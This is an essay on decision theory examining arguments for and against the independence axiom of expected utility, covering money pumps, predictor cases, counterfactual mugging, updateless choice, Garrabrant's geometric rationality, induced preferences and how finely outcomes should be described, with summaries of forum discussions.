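Kendiukhov also gives a reason why the rest of a lottery should affect how one ranks the parts that differ. In his example, you have a 90 percent chance of some prize C, and otherwise get either a certain $5,000 or an even gamble that doubles or halves your wealth. He thinks you can safely take the gamble if C is $1 million, but that the certain $5,000 becomes much more valuable if C is nothing. A commenter objected that the gamble carries a 5 percent risk of halving your wealth in either case. The million doesn't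 protect you from that loss, because you receive it only when you don't have to gamble. Another commenter noted that people who make the Allais choices do the opposite of what Kendiukhov's reasoning suggests, choosing the safer option when the common part pays $1 million and the riskier one when it pays nothing.

Kendiukhov's case rests partly on the number of theories that relax independence, including John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility and Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory. Thornley replied that, as far as he recalled, both were put forward to describe how people choose rather than how they should choose, though Buchak does defend a rank-dependent theory as a standard of rationality. Kendiukhov answered that he was pointing to a pattern across research programmes, whatever each theory was originally for. But a theory that gives up independence only because people violate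 it is weak evidence that they are right to violate it.

### Cyclic and incomplete preferences

If keeping to a plan protects an agent that violates independence, it might also protect agents that violate the other axioms. Thornley discussed this in a separate forum thread with another participant, who had come to think that an agent could avoid every money pump by choosing the best policy in advance and carrying it out. That would remove most of the justification for all the axioms, including transitivity. An agent that chooses a whole plan at the start won't choose a cycle of trades that leaves it with what it started with, minus the fees.

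Thornley agreed that this would stop the pumps but thought the drawback depended on the axiom. If the job candidate with cyclic preferences among the three professorships resolves to stop after two swaps, he will keep the associate professorship when the dean offers him the full one for another $20. He has to do this even though he strictly prefers the full professorship at that price. A third participant asked whether such an agent could be described as having changed its preferences so that they satisfy the axioms. Thornley said no, because no single utility function over the jobs fits the candidate's choices. The candidate would reliably keep the associate professorship at the end of the dean's series of offers, but reliably choose the full one, less the fee, if those were his only two options.

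The sequential argument for completeness is different because the agent can keep to a plan without acting against a strict preference. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, prefers A to A⁻, and has no preference between B and A⁻. It could trade A for B and then B for A⁻ without choosing against a preference, and end up with something worse than it started with. A plan to keep B after the first trade prevents this, and following the plan goes against no preference because the agent has none between B and A⁻. Gustafsson would still ask what is irrational about departing from the plan when the agent doesn't prefer to keep to it. But a defender of incomplete preferences only needs to say that keeping to it is permissible, and Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice doesn't apply here.

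The other participant at one point suspected that an agent using such plans would behave as if its preferences were complete. Thornley gave a counterexample in which an agent trades A for B, then B for A, and then refuses to trade A for an improved version of B. An agent with complete preferences would make the first two trades only if it were indifferent between A and B, so it should accept the improved B, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences can refuse it.

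The participant also suggested that independence might be a special case, because its money pump exploits the agent's response to new information. The dean's offers involve no chance events, and the candidate learns nothing between them that he couldn't have known at the start. The ticket holder, however, learns how the die landed, and separability requires her to ignore the other ways it might have landed.

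### When the branch that did not occur affects the payoff

In the ticket holder's tree, she can ignore those other results when she works out what each choice will pay, because if the die shows 5 or 6, she gets nothing whether or not she would have accepted the swap. If a predictor is involved, what she gets on a 5 or 6 can depend on whether she would have accepted.

Suppose that after she has decided about the seal, but before the roll, a reliable predictor predicts what she would do if the roll is 1 to 4. If it expects her to end up with the coin toss, it arranges for her to get $1 million on a 5 or 6. If it expects her to swap, she gets nothing on a 5 or 6, as before. This time, she satisfies all four axioms over outcomes, with a utility of 0 for nothing, 0.6 for $1 million and 1 for $3 million. The coin toss is therefore worth 0.5 to her, less than a sure million.

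| Plan | Value without the predictor | Value with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Pay for the seal | 0.33, less the fee | 0.53, less the fee |
| Leave the ticket unsealed, then swap | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Without the predictor, she plans to swap, still wants to swap after the die shows 3, and has no reason to buy the seal. With the predictor, her best plan is to refuse both offers. But if the die shows 3, she can no longer win the money for a 5 or 6, and the million is worth more to her than the coin toss, so a causal or evidential reasoner would swap. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and pays for the seal, although refusing both offers would have given her the same lottery for free. The trader has therefore money-pumped someone who satisfies independence over outcomes.

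Hammond's argument breaks down at its fourth step, which assumes that C is the same whichever option the agent plans to pick. Write C_A for what she gets on a 5 or 6 if the predictor expects her to choose A, and C_B for what she gets if it expects her to choose B. The two plans then lead to

pA + (1 − p)C_A and pB + (1 − p)C_B.

She can prefer A to B and still prefer the second lottery, because C_B may be better than C_A. Here A is the sure million and B is the coin toss, so C_A is nothing and C_B is another $1 million. Separability and dynamic consistency therefore no longer entail independence over her plans. Without the predictor, satisfying independence over outcomes guarantees that she will be dynamically consistent, but with the predictor it does not.

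The predictor doesn't resolve Gustafsson's dilemma, since the agent still has to turn down a million she prefers in order to keep to her plan. But the predictor makes it harder to infer from exploitability that preferences are irrational. By Gustafsson's standard, preferences that could force a person to be exploitable are irrational in every situation, so once problems with predictors are included, an ordinary attitude to money would count as irrational. A defender of the argument could avoid this conclusion by excluding problems in which payoffs depend on forecasts of the agent's choices. The money pump would then support independence over outcomes, but not independence over policies when a predictor is present.

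A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* offered a case in which Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a coin, tells you the result and asks you for $1. Omega has also predicted whether you would have paid if the coin had landed the other way, and your payoff depends on that prediction. If being predicted to pay is worth more than $1 to you, people who would pay on both results end up richer than people who would refuse on both, however the coin lands. Yet once you know the result, paying seems only to cost you $1, unless you treat your decision as evidence of what you would have done on the other result. Kendiukhov replied that the case mainly challenges causal decision theory and has more in common with Newcomb's problem than with a pure violation of independence. The people who pay do not need unusual preferences over lotteries, because they end up with more money on either result.

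## Whether updateless agents reject independence

An updateless agent pays Omega the $1 because the policy that looked best before the toss includes paying. Updateless choice is harder to defend when the agent pays on one result of the toss and could have collected only on the other.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described such a case in the LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, which is honest and can predict you, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, and asks you for $100. It says that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Your decision will have no other effect.

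If utility is proportional to money, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying looks like a pure loss of $100. A causal reasoner refuses because paying brings about nothing good. An evidential reasoner also refuses, since it already knows the result and paying can't be evidence of heads. An updateless agent pays because that policy is worth more before the toss.

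This is consistent with independence over outcomes. Since the agent would rather lose nothing than lose $100, independence requires it to prefer an even chance of $0 or $10,000 to an even chance of −$100 or $10,000, and the updateless agent does. But no policy leads to the preferred lottery because, as in the ticket holder's game with a predictor, the two policies also differ in what they yield on the other result.

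One LessWrong commenter thought the puzzle came from confusing two simple tasks. In one, you submit a program that prints 0 or 1, and printing 1 costs you $100. In the other, printing 1 wins $10,000 or loses $100 with equal probability. The best program prints 0 in the first task and 1 in the second, and the commenter saw no reason why one program should be best for both. Nesov replied that you could make any decision before the toss that you could make after seeing it, by choosing an instruction for each result. This is a good reason to choose a whole policy if you get the chance, but it doesn't show that someone who first hears of the game after tails should act as if she had chosen one.

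### Uncertainty about where you are

In *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Wei Dai argued that the axiom fails for indexical uncertainty, uncertainty about where or when you are in the world. He thought independence makes sense for ordinary uncertainty because only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others shouldn't affect what you want in this one. But two places in the same world are both actual, and what happens in one can affect what you want in the other.

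In his example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you press C. If exactly one vaccine works and you don't know which, pressing C guarantees that one of you gets it, while pressing A or B gives you an even chance.

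Let p be your probability of being the original, and let A and B stand for "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B". Independence then requires that

pA + (1 − p)A is better than pB + (1 − p)A

exactly when

pA + (1 − p)B is better than pB + (1 − p)B.

The first comparison is false because two doses of A are worse than one dose of each vaccine, and the second is true because one dose of each is better than two doses of B. So "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own.

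Dai saw that describing the consequence as "both of us get vaccine A" would avoid the violation. But the consequence is then the same in both rooms, so your probability of being the original plays no part in the decision. He concluded that such probabilities need a new meaning within decision theory. A commenter recast the example as a game in which two players in separate rooms each win $100 if they press different numbers, and asked what was so interesting about it.

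The commenter's version supports the view that independence holds over complete outcomes. It can still fail over policies, as it did for the absent-minded driver. Suppose that button C is missing and that you and your copy each toss your own coin, pressing A with probability x and B otherwise. The chance that at least one of you gets a working vaccine is ½ + x(1 − x). This chance is ¾ if you each press A or B with equal probability, but only ½ if you both always press A or both always press B.

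Another commenter worked through a case with money. You enter a room twice, and because of amnesia you can't tell which visit is which. Button X pays $100 with probability p at each press. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but only if it hasn't paid already. Always pressing X is worth 200p dollars, and always pressing Y is worth 150(2p − p²), so Y is better when p is below 2/3 and X is better when p is above it. Switching from Y to X as p rises doesn't violate independence. The axiom would require you to press Y for every p if both buttons paid with probability p, since $150 is better than $100. But on a visit chosen at random, Y pays with probability p(1 − p/2), because it may have paid on the earlier visit.

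### Possible worlds that affect each other

In reply to Dai's post, Nesov wrote that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can "trade with each other". In his view, independence is an approximation that fails when minds can study what would have happened. Two places in one world can affect each other through ordinary physics, but two possible results of a coin toss can do so only through something like Omega.

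Nesov gave an example of such a trade. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two agents will exist, and each can produce either one unit of what it values or three units of what the other values. Before the toss, each can expect half a unit if both would serve their own values, and one and a half if both would serve the other's. A critic answered that this was an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with the prisoners in different possible worlds, and that Nesov had given no mechanism to make them cooperate. Nesov's example does require each agent to know whether the other would keep the bargain. Omega supplies that knowledge in counterfactual mugging, but most coin tosses involve no such predictor.

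Nesov also described the breakdown by counting the numbers needed to represent a preference. Suppose an agent has three possible actions on heads and three on tails. If the branches don't interact, six numbers are enough, one for each action in each branch, and the value of a policy is the sum of two of them. If a predictor makes the branches interact, the value of a policy may no longer be such a sum, and the agent may need nine numbers, one for each pair of actions. But all nine can still be expected values of a single utility function over outcomes, so needing nine is no reason to give up expected utility.

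Dai's own proposal kept expected utility too. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, he recalled that updateless decision theory came partly out of this discussion and that he wrote it up two months later. That version still maximized expected utility under uncertainty about mathematical facts, though he called this a temporary placeholder and says the problem remains open.

### Garrabrant's challenge to utility theory

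In December 2022, the decision theory researcher Scott Garrabrant went further and called expected utility maximization a mistake, in a forum comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length. As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes or implies that when you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. An updateless agent still cares about them. He thought the discovery of updateless choice should therefore have led people to reject utility theory, and that they had failed to notice.

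Hammond's argument fits this description because it relies on separability, which an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging has given up. Garrabrant still told other participants that rational agents can have utility functions, though they don't have to, and that he knew of no good argument for requiring an updateless agent to satisfy independence. Such an agent could start with any complete ranking of lotteries, even one that isn't linear in probabilities, work out which lottery each policy leads to, and choose the policy whose lottery it ranks highest.

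A commenter on Kendiukhov's post doubted that updateless decision theory violates independence at all. The commenter wrote that an agent that acts on a good policy may seem to violate the axiom in its local choices but "still obeys independence when choosing a policy". Such an agent has a numerical utility function, though it is defined over different objects from a causal reasoner's.

This is right about updateless agents that maximize expected outcome utility, but the independence they obey is over the lotteries that policies lead to. As in Newcomb's problem with a coin, whether they also obey it over the policies themselves depends on how Omega treats people who randomize. Suppose your policy is to pay with probability r. If Omega gives you $10,000r on heads, your policy is worth $4,950r, which is linear in r. If Omega gives you $10,000 only when r is 1, any lower r is worth −$50r. Refusing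 is then better than paying with a probability between 0 and 1, although paying for certain is best.

The commenter's defence doesn't cover an agent that uses Garrabrant's procedure with a nonlinear ranking. Nesov pointed out that it is hard to say what would be incoherent about this agent. An updateless agent makes a single decision, the choice of a policy, so there is no other decision for it to be consistent with. Any single choice is also compatible with some utility function, even if it is only one that rates all outcomes equally. To find a violation, we have to ask what the agent would have chosen from a different set of policies. Nesov didn't think this settled the matter in Garrabrant's favour. He thought that a decision theory needs some notion of coherence, which updatelessness lacks, and that expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness is.

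### A rule that multiplies utilities

Garrabrant has also proposed a ranking that violates independence over outcomes, which he calls geometric rationality. The agent has several utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1. They might belong to different people, or represent different things that one person wants. The agent calculates the expected value of each function and then takes the geometric mean of the results. For two functions with equal weight, the value of a lottery L is

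G(L) = √(E[u₁] × E[u₂]),

where each expectation is taken over L. Each expectation is linear in probabilities, but their product is quadratic. An agent with only one utility function simply maximizes its expected value.

Such an agent can prefer a coin toss to either of its results when no predictor is involved. Dai had earlier described two AI systems that want to merge. One wants at least 60 percent of the accessible universe turned into paperclips and the other wants the same for staples, and each assigns utility 1 to success and 0 to failure. A merged system that maximized the sum of these utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other system would refuse to merge. Under Garrabrant's rule, certain success at either goal is worth √(1 × 0) = 0, and a fair toss between them is worth √(½ × ½) = ½.

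Somebody suggested that the two systems could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary expected-utility maximizer for the winner. This gives each its half chance, and the new system satisfies all the axioms. But the pair, considered as one agent, still prefers the toss to either goal, so the violation only moves to an earlier stage.

### Alice, Bob and California

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, whom he treats as a single agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would choose Boston. But there is an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, and if he does, they will go there. California is much better for Bob than either city, and about as good for Alice as Boston. Since Bob will probably do so well, they agree to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come.

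So they prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer an 80 percent chance of California and a 20 percent chance of Atlanta to an 80 percent chance of California and a 20 percent chance of Boston. This violates independence. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but his description fits Bob assigning 0.1 to Atlanta, 0.5 to Boston and 1 to California, and Alice assigning 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The square root doesn't affect the ranking, so the table shows the product.

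| Plan | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.295 | 1.18 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.2 |

The product is higher for Boston when there is no chance of California and higher for Atlanta when the chance is 80 percent. The sum is higher for Boston in both cases. With these utilities, the product is higher for Atlanta whenever the chance of an offer is above one third.

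Unlike the agent in counterfactual mugging, Alice and Bob face no predictor, and California is the same whichever city they would have chosen instead. The agent pays Omega because a policy of paying leads to a lottery with higher expected utility. Alice and Bob would make the same choice even if a machine that nobody could influence drew the result. They don't rank lotteries by expected utility, so they can't be defended by saying that they merely have a utility function over policies.

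### The couple and the penny

A trader could try to exploit them. They choose the plan with Atlanta as the alternative, then learn that Bob hasn't got the job. The trader now offers to let them move to Boston for a penny. Since they prefer Boston to Atlanta, it seems they should pay.

Garrabrant answers that the couple don't want to switch. Bob does very well in the possible worlds where he goes to California, so he can accept a worse result in this one. They keep counting those worlds after learning they aren't in one of them. In effect they give up separability, as a resolute chooser does, but they don't need to have made a plan. In Garrabrant's example, they had assumed they were moving to California and never discussed the alternative. When the employer withdraws the offer, they work out what they would have agreed to beforehand and go to Atlanta.

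This partly answers the complaint that resolute choice depends on when somebody happened to make a plan. But the couple still need a time from which to assess the odds. If Bob had an 80 percent chance of an offer last week and a 10 percent chance last year, the numbers in the table favour Atlanta on last week's odds and Boston on last year's. Garrabrant's answer protects the couple from the trader only if they keep assessing the odds from the same time.

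*On The Independence Axiom* discusses Benja Fallenstein's 2012 defence of expected utility, which is relevant to the couple because it also concerns an agent that chooses among complete plans. Fallenstein imagines a perfect reasoner that surveys every plan and picks the best on your behalf. She argues that independence amounts to a simple principle about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make an option look better than it does now, and the other result would make it look no worse, you should already think better of it.

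By this principle, the couple should prefer the plan with Boston from the start, because the choice between Atlanta and Boston makes no difference if Bob gets the offer, and Boston looks better if he doesn't. Kendiukhov accepts this argument for a reasoner that stands outside time, but thinks that real agents, who face their decisions in sequence, needn't reason that way. A commenter objected, rightly it seems, that updateless theories also stand outside time. Garrabrant has a better reply to the argument. The principle assumes that once the couple know there is no offer, they will compare Boston and Atlanta without regard to California, and he denies that they should. Choosing among complete plans therefore doesn't lead to independence unless one adds the assumption he disputes.

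### Does the couple have preferences?

Some commenters objected that the example shows a compromise between two people rather than the preferences of one rational agent. Bob still wants to live in Boston, and he goes to Atlanta because breaking their agreement would upset Alice. One commenter also claimed that both could do better with a kind of insurance, in which they move to Boston if the offer falls through and Bob more than compensates Alice. Garrabrant agreed that if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum, which satisfies independence, but he had chosen a decision too large for easy compensation. He also asked why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't, since he thinks one person may reasonably treat competing desires the same way.

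The same commenter cited a theorem, proved by the economist John Harsanyi in the 1950s, that a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group is to be rational in the way individuals are. The theorem assumes that the group satisfies the expected utility axioms, including independence, so it shows what Garrabrant has to give up but can't prove that he is wrong to do so.

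Another critic proposed representing the couple by an ordinary utility function that depends on both where they live and whether Bob gets the offer. The critic set Bob's utilities at 0 for Atlanta, 0.5 for Boston and 1 for California, and Alice's at 0.3 for Atlanta and 0 elsewhere. The combined function uses Bob's utilities if he gets the offer and Alice's if he doesn't. (The posted version assigns the 0.3 to California when there is no offer, which must be a slip.) The plan with Atlanta as the alternative is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, and the plan with Boston is worth 0.8. Maximizing this function therefore leads to the couple's decision and satisfies independence. The critic also thought this account was more natural, because agents care about events in the world and their preferences shouldn't depend on their own probabilities.

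The function works for the one decision that Garrabrant describes, but it would fail if Bob's chance of an offer had been 20 percent. With the utilities in the table, the plan with Boston would then have a product of 0.18 and the plan with Atlanta about 0.151, so the couple would go to Boston if the offer didn't come. The critic's function would still give Atlanta the higher value, because it assigns fixed values to each city with and without an offer. No other fixed values would match the couple's choices in both cases, since in both they end up without an offer and choose between the same two cities. A single utility function could represent their choices only if each outcome included how likely the offer had been.

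## Where outcomes end and policies begin

An outcome that includes how likely Bob's job offer had been describes both where the couple live and the gamble they took, so it resembles a policy. The participant who proposed Omega's game pointed out that the boundary is also unclear for getting money, which seems like an outcome but is itself a policy in a wider game.

Preferences between sums of money are therefore *induced preferences*, which are preferences over means, derived from preferences over final outcomes. Any experiment that tests the axioms by offering people money tests induced preferences. If these don't have to satisfy independence, the Allais choices may not show that anyone is irrational.

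### When money behaves like an outcome

Suppose a person's final utility depends on the sum x that she receives and on some action a, such as which flat she rents. Call this utility u(x, a). If she learns the sum before she acts, she can choose the best action for each sum. A lottery that gives her each x with probability p(x) is then worth

Σ p(x) · max_a u(x, a).

The maximum is a fixed number for each sum, so it works as a utility function for money. The value of the lottery is linear in the probabilities, so independence holds. The axioms therefore apply to money even though it is only a means.

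If she has to act before she learns the sum, she must choose one action for the whole lottery F, which is then worth

V(F) = max_a Σ p(x) · u(x, a).

The value of a sum of money now depends on the other sums she might get and how likely they are, because these also affect which action is best. *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and induced preferences* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) and *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (Machina, 1984) are two standard treatments of such preferences.

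### Packing before the prize is known

Suppose you have won a holiday, which will be either a beach trip or a ski trip, and you have to pack one bag before you find out which. The utilities are:

| | Beach trip | Ski trip |
|---|---|---|
| Packed for the beach | 10 | 2 |
| Packed for skiing | 2 | 9 |

Let p be the probability of the beach trip. Packing for the beach is worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, and packing for skiing is worth 2p + 9(1 − p), or 9 − 7p. You will pack for whichever is worth more, so

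V(p) = max(2 + 8p, 9 − 7p).

A beach trip is worth 10 units of utility if you know about it before you pack, and a ski trip is worth 9. If a fair coin decides between them after you pack, the best you can do is pack for the beach and expect 6, which is less than either trip is worth for certain. If somebody tosses the coin before you pack, you can expect 9.5, so you would give up as much as 3.5 units to learn the result before packing.

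These preferences violate independence. You prefer the beach to skiing, but if you mix each evenly with skiing, the first becomes a lottery worth 6 while the second is still a guaranteed ski trip worth 9.

The value function is *convex*, meaning that its graph lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points. This holds for any set of actions and prizes. Each action's expected utility is linear in the probabilities. If F and G are two lotteries, a person who faces an even mixture of them has to choose one action for both, and that action can't do better against F than the best action for F, or better against G than the best action for G. So

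V(½F + ½G) ≤ ½V(F) + ½V(G).

The helpful Omega's value function had the same shape. Omega had to choose one move for both results of a hidden coin, just as you have to pack one bag for both trips. Tossing the coin before you pack corresponds to showing Omega the coin. The packing example needs no predictor because you act on the odds yourself.

### Preferences about when to find out

An observer who never sees the bag might conclude that you dislike suspense. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for people who distinguish between lotteries by when they resolve, even if the prizes and probabilities are the same. No single utility function over the payoffs can represent such a person's choices.

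Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, prove that a broad class of preferences for early resolution can be represented as if the person took an unobserved action before learning the result. In one of their examples, a woman may get a promotion in a few years. She has an obvious reason to want to know now if she can save or borrow, but she may want to know even if she can't, perhaps to choose furniture that suits her future income or to prepare herself mentally. In another, a family prefers one school to another whichever house they buy, but still wants to know which school will admit their child before choosing a house.

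According to Ergin and Sarver, the hidden action in Kreps and Porteus's model never changes how the person ranks the prizes, whereas in Machina's model it can. Packing fits Machina's model, since someone who has packed swimwear would rather go to the beach, and someone who has packed ski clothes would rather ski.

An example of the first kind is a course that costs 4 units of utility and doubles the value of whichever trip you get. Suppose that without the course one trip is worth 8 and the other 2. If you know you will get the better trip, you take the course and get 12. If you know you will get the worse one, you skip it and get 2. If the odds are even and you must decide before learning the result, you take the course and expect 6, whereas learning the result first would let you expect 7. You therefore prefer to know early, but you rank all lotteries that resolve late by their average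 value without the course, so independence holds among them. This example violates indifference to timing, whereas the packing example violates independence even among lotteries that resolve at the same time.

The experimental evidence doesn't clearly support the packing explanation. If people prepared for the results of lotteries, a delay should make them keener on guaranteed prizes, but the subjects in *Risk Preferences at Different Time Periods* took more risks when both the result and the payment came later, though they may have had nothing to prepare for. *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) describes an experiment that estimated how much people would pay for early resolution. These amounts were negatively correlated with the amounts that a widely used economic model predicted from the same people's attitudes to time and risk. So people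 may have real preferences about timing, but not for the reasons economists usually assume.

### Trips, laptops and the Allais choices

The LessWrong user kilobug used a similar example to argue against the axiom itself in *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*. He prefers a trip to Ecuador over a laptop, and a laptop over a trip to Iceland. Independence therefore requires him to prefer a 50/50 lottery between Ecuador and the laptop over a 50/50 lottery between Ecuador and Iceland. But with the second lottery he knows he will travel, so he can ask for time off, apply for a passport and buy a laptop. He can't plan nearly as well with the first.

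Later in the thread he gave an example. A grandmother offers either a trip around the world, worth $2,000 to him, or a driving licence, worth $1,850. The trip requires $100 of paperwork in advance. If he is sure to get what she offers, the trip is worth $1,900 after paperwork, so he prefers it to the licence. But if he has only a 50 percent chance of getting it, the trip is worth $900, because he pays for the paperwork whether or not he gets the trip, and the licence is worth $925. He should prefer the licence whenever the chance is below two thirds. If she tossed the coin before he had to pay, a 50 percent chance of the trip would be worth $950, and he would still prefer the trip.

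kilobug thought the same reasoning might justify the Allais choices, since only option 1A lets people plan around a certain sum. This is possible if there is a delay. Suppose that utility equals thousands of dollars and that a woman can sign a contract today. The contract is worth an extra 5 to her if she gets either sum of money, but it bankrupts her if she gets nothing, which has a utility of −200.

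| Option | She learns the result after deciding whether to sign | She learns the result before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: $24,000 for certain | 29 | 29 |
| 1B: 33/34 chance of $27,000 | 26.2 | 31.1 |
| 2A: 34% chance of $24,000 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 2B: 33% chance of $27,000 | 8.9 | 10.6 |

If she has to decide before the draw, she will sign only when the money is certain, so she prefers 1A and 2B. If she learns the result first, she prefers 1B and 2B, which satisfies independence. The Allais choices therefore make sense for her only when she has to decide something before the draw.

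One commenter objected that someone who chooses 1A is certain of the outcome for perhaps a few seconds longer and has no decisions to make in that time. kilobug answered that the Allais problem doesn't specify when the draw takes place. That is a fair criticism of how people state the problem, but it doesn't justify making the same choices when told that the draw is immediate.

### Describing the outcomes more fully

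A commenter called benelliott replied to kilobug's post that "a trip to Ecuador" isn't an outcome, because it doesn't specify whether the traveller has prepared. There are six outcomes, since he can receive each of the three prizes with or without having prepared. If he would rather have a well-prepared trip to Iceland than a laptop and a useless backpack, then once he has prepared, independence itself requires him to choose the lottery between the two trips.

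kilobug called this "mangling" the choices to make them fit the axiom. If the theory can handle real choices only after somebody has converted them into a much larger set of artificial ones, he argued, that conversion should be part of the theory. Benelliott answered that treating a prepared trip and an unprepared trip as one outcome had been the mistake. He compared it to "disproving" transitivity with three tennis players who each beat one of the others. The example shows something about tennis, but nobody had claimed that the axiom applied to tennis players.

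Benelliott's argument is stronger, since the theorem concerns lotteries over complete outcomes. But kilobug then asked how much an outcome's description should include. The usual illustration of independence is that someone who prefers an apple to an orange should also prefer a lottery between an apple and cholera to one between an orange and cholera. If outcomes are complete histories, the winner of the first lottery gets an apple after nearly catching cholera, which differs from just getting an apple. No outcome would then appear in two different choices, so the axiom would never apply.

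Benelliott agreed, and compared independence to Euclidean geometry, which is useful even though no edge of a desk is perfectly straight. In most decisions, the memory of what else might have happened matters so little that we can treat the two apples as the same. He suggested that this is usually safe once the result is known, but that decisions made during a long wait for the result should go into the description. kilobug asked whether there was a way to measure the error. Benelliott thought this was part of the general problem of working out one's utility function.

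Fallenstein's 2012 defence of expected utility includes in the outcome only what matters to your final values. By this definition, if nearly catching cholera doesn't change how much you value an apple, the near miss isn't part of the outcome.

### The parent and the car

Fallenstein applies this definition to a parent who has an old car to give to one of two children. Like Machina's mother with the treat, the parent doesn't mind which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than choose. This preference seems to violate independence. Fallenstein asks whether the parent should be equally happy to let the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher decide which of them was better behaved, assuming each child is equally likely to get the car.

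Most parents would prefer the coin. Because the coin and the teacher give each child the same probability of getting the car, this preference conflicts with the earlier assumption that a person's preferences between actions depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes. It doesn't violate independence, and anyone who objects to independence because of the coin should already have objected to the earlier assumption.

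She solves this as Gustafsson does for the mother, by counting "the younger child got the car after a coin toss" and "the younger child got the car because I chose her" as different outcomes. She doesn't let the parent value a 50 percent probability as such, because she thinks a probability is not a property of the world. The parent's *belief* that each child had an even chance is a property of the world, but the teacher would produce the same belief, so it can't be quite what the parent wants either.

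Fallenstein lets people care about any feature of the world, but their preferences must not depend on who is making the decision. She imagines two AI systems with the same goals and beliefs, one of which controls the stock markets and the other the world's nuclear weapons. Neither wants to blow up the Earth, but if each cared about whether it was itself able to do so, their interests would conflict even though they had the same preferences. On this view, a parent may want a coin to decide who gets the car, but must want that no matter who makes the decision. This restriction is substantial, because many people care more about not committing theft themselves than about preventing theft in general, and the four axioms don't make that irrational.

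### Can anything violate the axiom?

A commenter on Kendiukhov's post asked whether any pattern of choices would clearly violate independence, since one can always say that the outcomes weren't described in enough detail. No pattern would, unless there is some limit on the descriptions. If every outcome includes the option a person chose and the options she turned down, we can assign a utility of 1 to every outcome of an option she would choose and 0 to every outcome of an option she would reject. She then maximizes expected utility whatever she does.

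The same method removes money pumps. In a comment thread, Steven Byrnes describes a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and eventually gets back a pizza he has already given up. He seems to be wasting his money, unless he doesn't care about pizza and is paying for the fun of making the waiter run to the kitchen. Byrnes concludes that if utility can depend on anything at all, the claim that a person should have a utility function is "true but trivial".

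Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call this way of defending the axioms the redefinition strategy, and note that Richard Bradley's 2017 book on decision theory largely endorses it. Schwarz would also keep the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and put any restrictions on the utility function instead. He mentions that Richard Pettigrew has rewritten Buchak's theory in this form, but also that Mongin and Baccelli consider the approach "utterly unpractical" for models of regret. Schwarz concedes that they may be right, and that for some purposes it may be easier to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule.

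One can sometimes design a choice that rules out a particular redescription. Another of Kendiukhov's commenters proposed a version of the Allais choices in which the money goes to a charity and the person choosing never finds out how much it received, so disappointment can't be part of the outcome. Someone who still prefers a certain million euros in the first choice and the riskier option in the second must either violate independence or care about something else, such as having taken a risk with the charity's money.

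### Broome's constraint

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a general rule that two outcomes may count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Someone accused of inconsistency therefore can't answer the charge by pointing to a difference that it makes no sense to care about.

The job candidate with cyclic preferences shows why some limit is necessary. Suppose we describe each of the three professorships together with the one he turned down for it. We then have six outcomes instead of three, and his preferences no longer form a cycle, because "a full professorship after refusing the associate one" and "a full professorship after refusing the assistant one" are different outcomes. Under Broome's constraint, the candidate has to explain why it is rational to care which job he refused. If he can't, the two outcomes count as one and his preferences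 are cyclic again.

The parent passes this test easily, because it is reasonable to care whether each child had a fair chance. It is harder to say whether a person who makes the Allais choices passes. In the discussion of *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, one participant argued that if it is rational to prefer earning $100 to stealing it, it can be just as rational to prefer getting it safely to getting it by a gamble. Another replied that the cases differ because whether a decision was risky depends on what the agent knew. In the theory, outcomes don't include the agent's own knowledge or way of deciding. The first participant found this too restrictive, since outcomes can presumably include what your loved ones know. The second suggested that some restriction is unavoidable, because no rationality theorem would hold if agents could have preferences over all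 their decisions.

Broome rejects *moderate Humeanism*, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. He argues that the requirement to be coherent doesn't constrain preferences until one has decided which differences people may care about. Because that decision goes beyond coherence, he concludes that decision theory can't require only coherence. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends moderate Humeanism, arguing that standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant to the agent.

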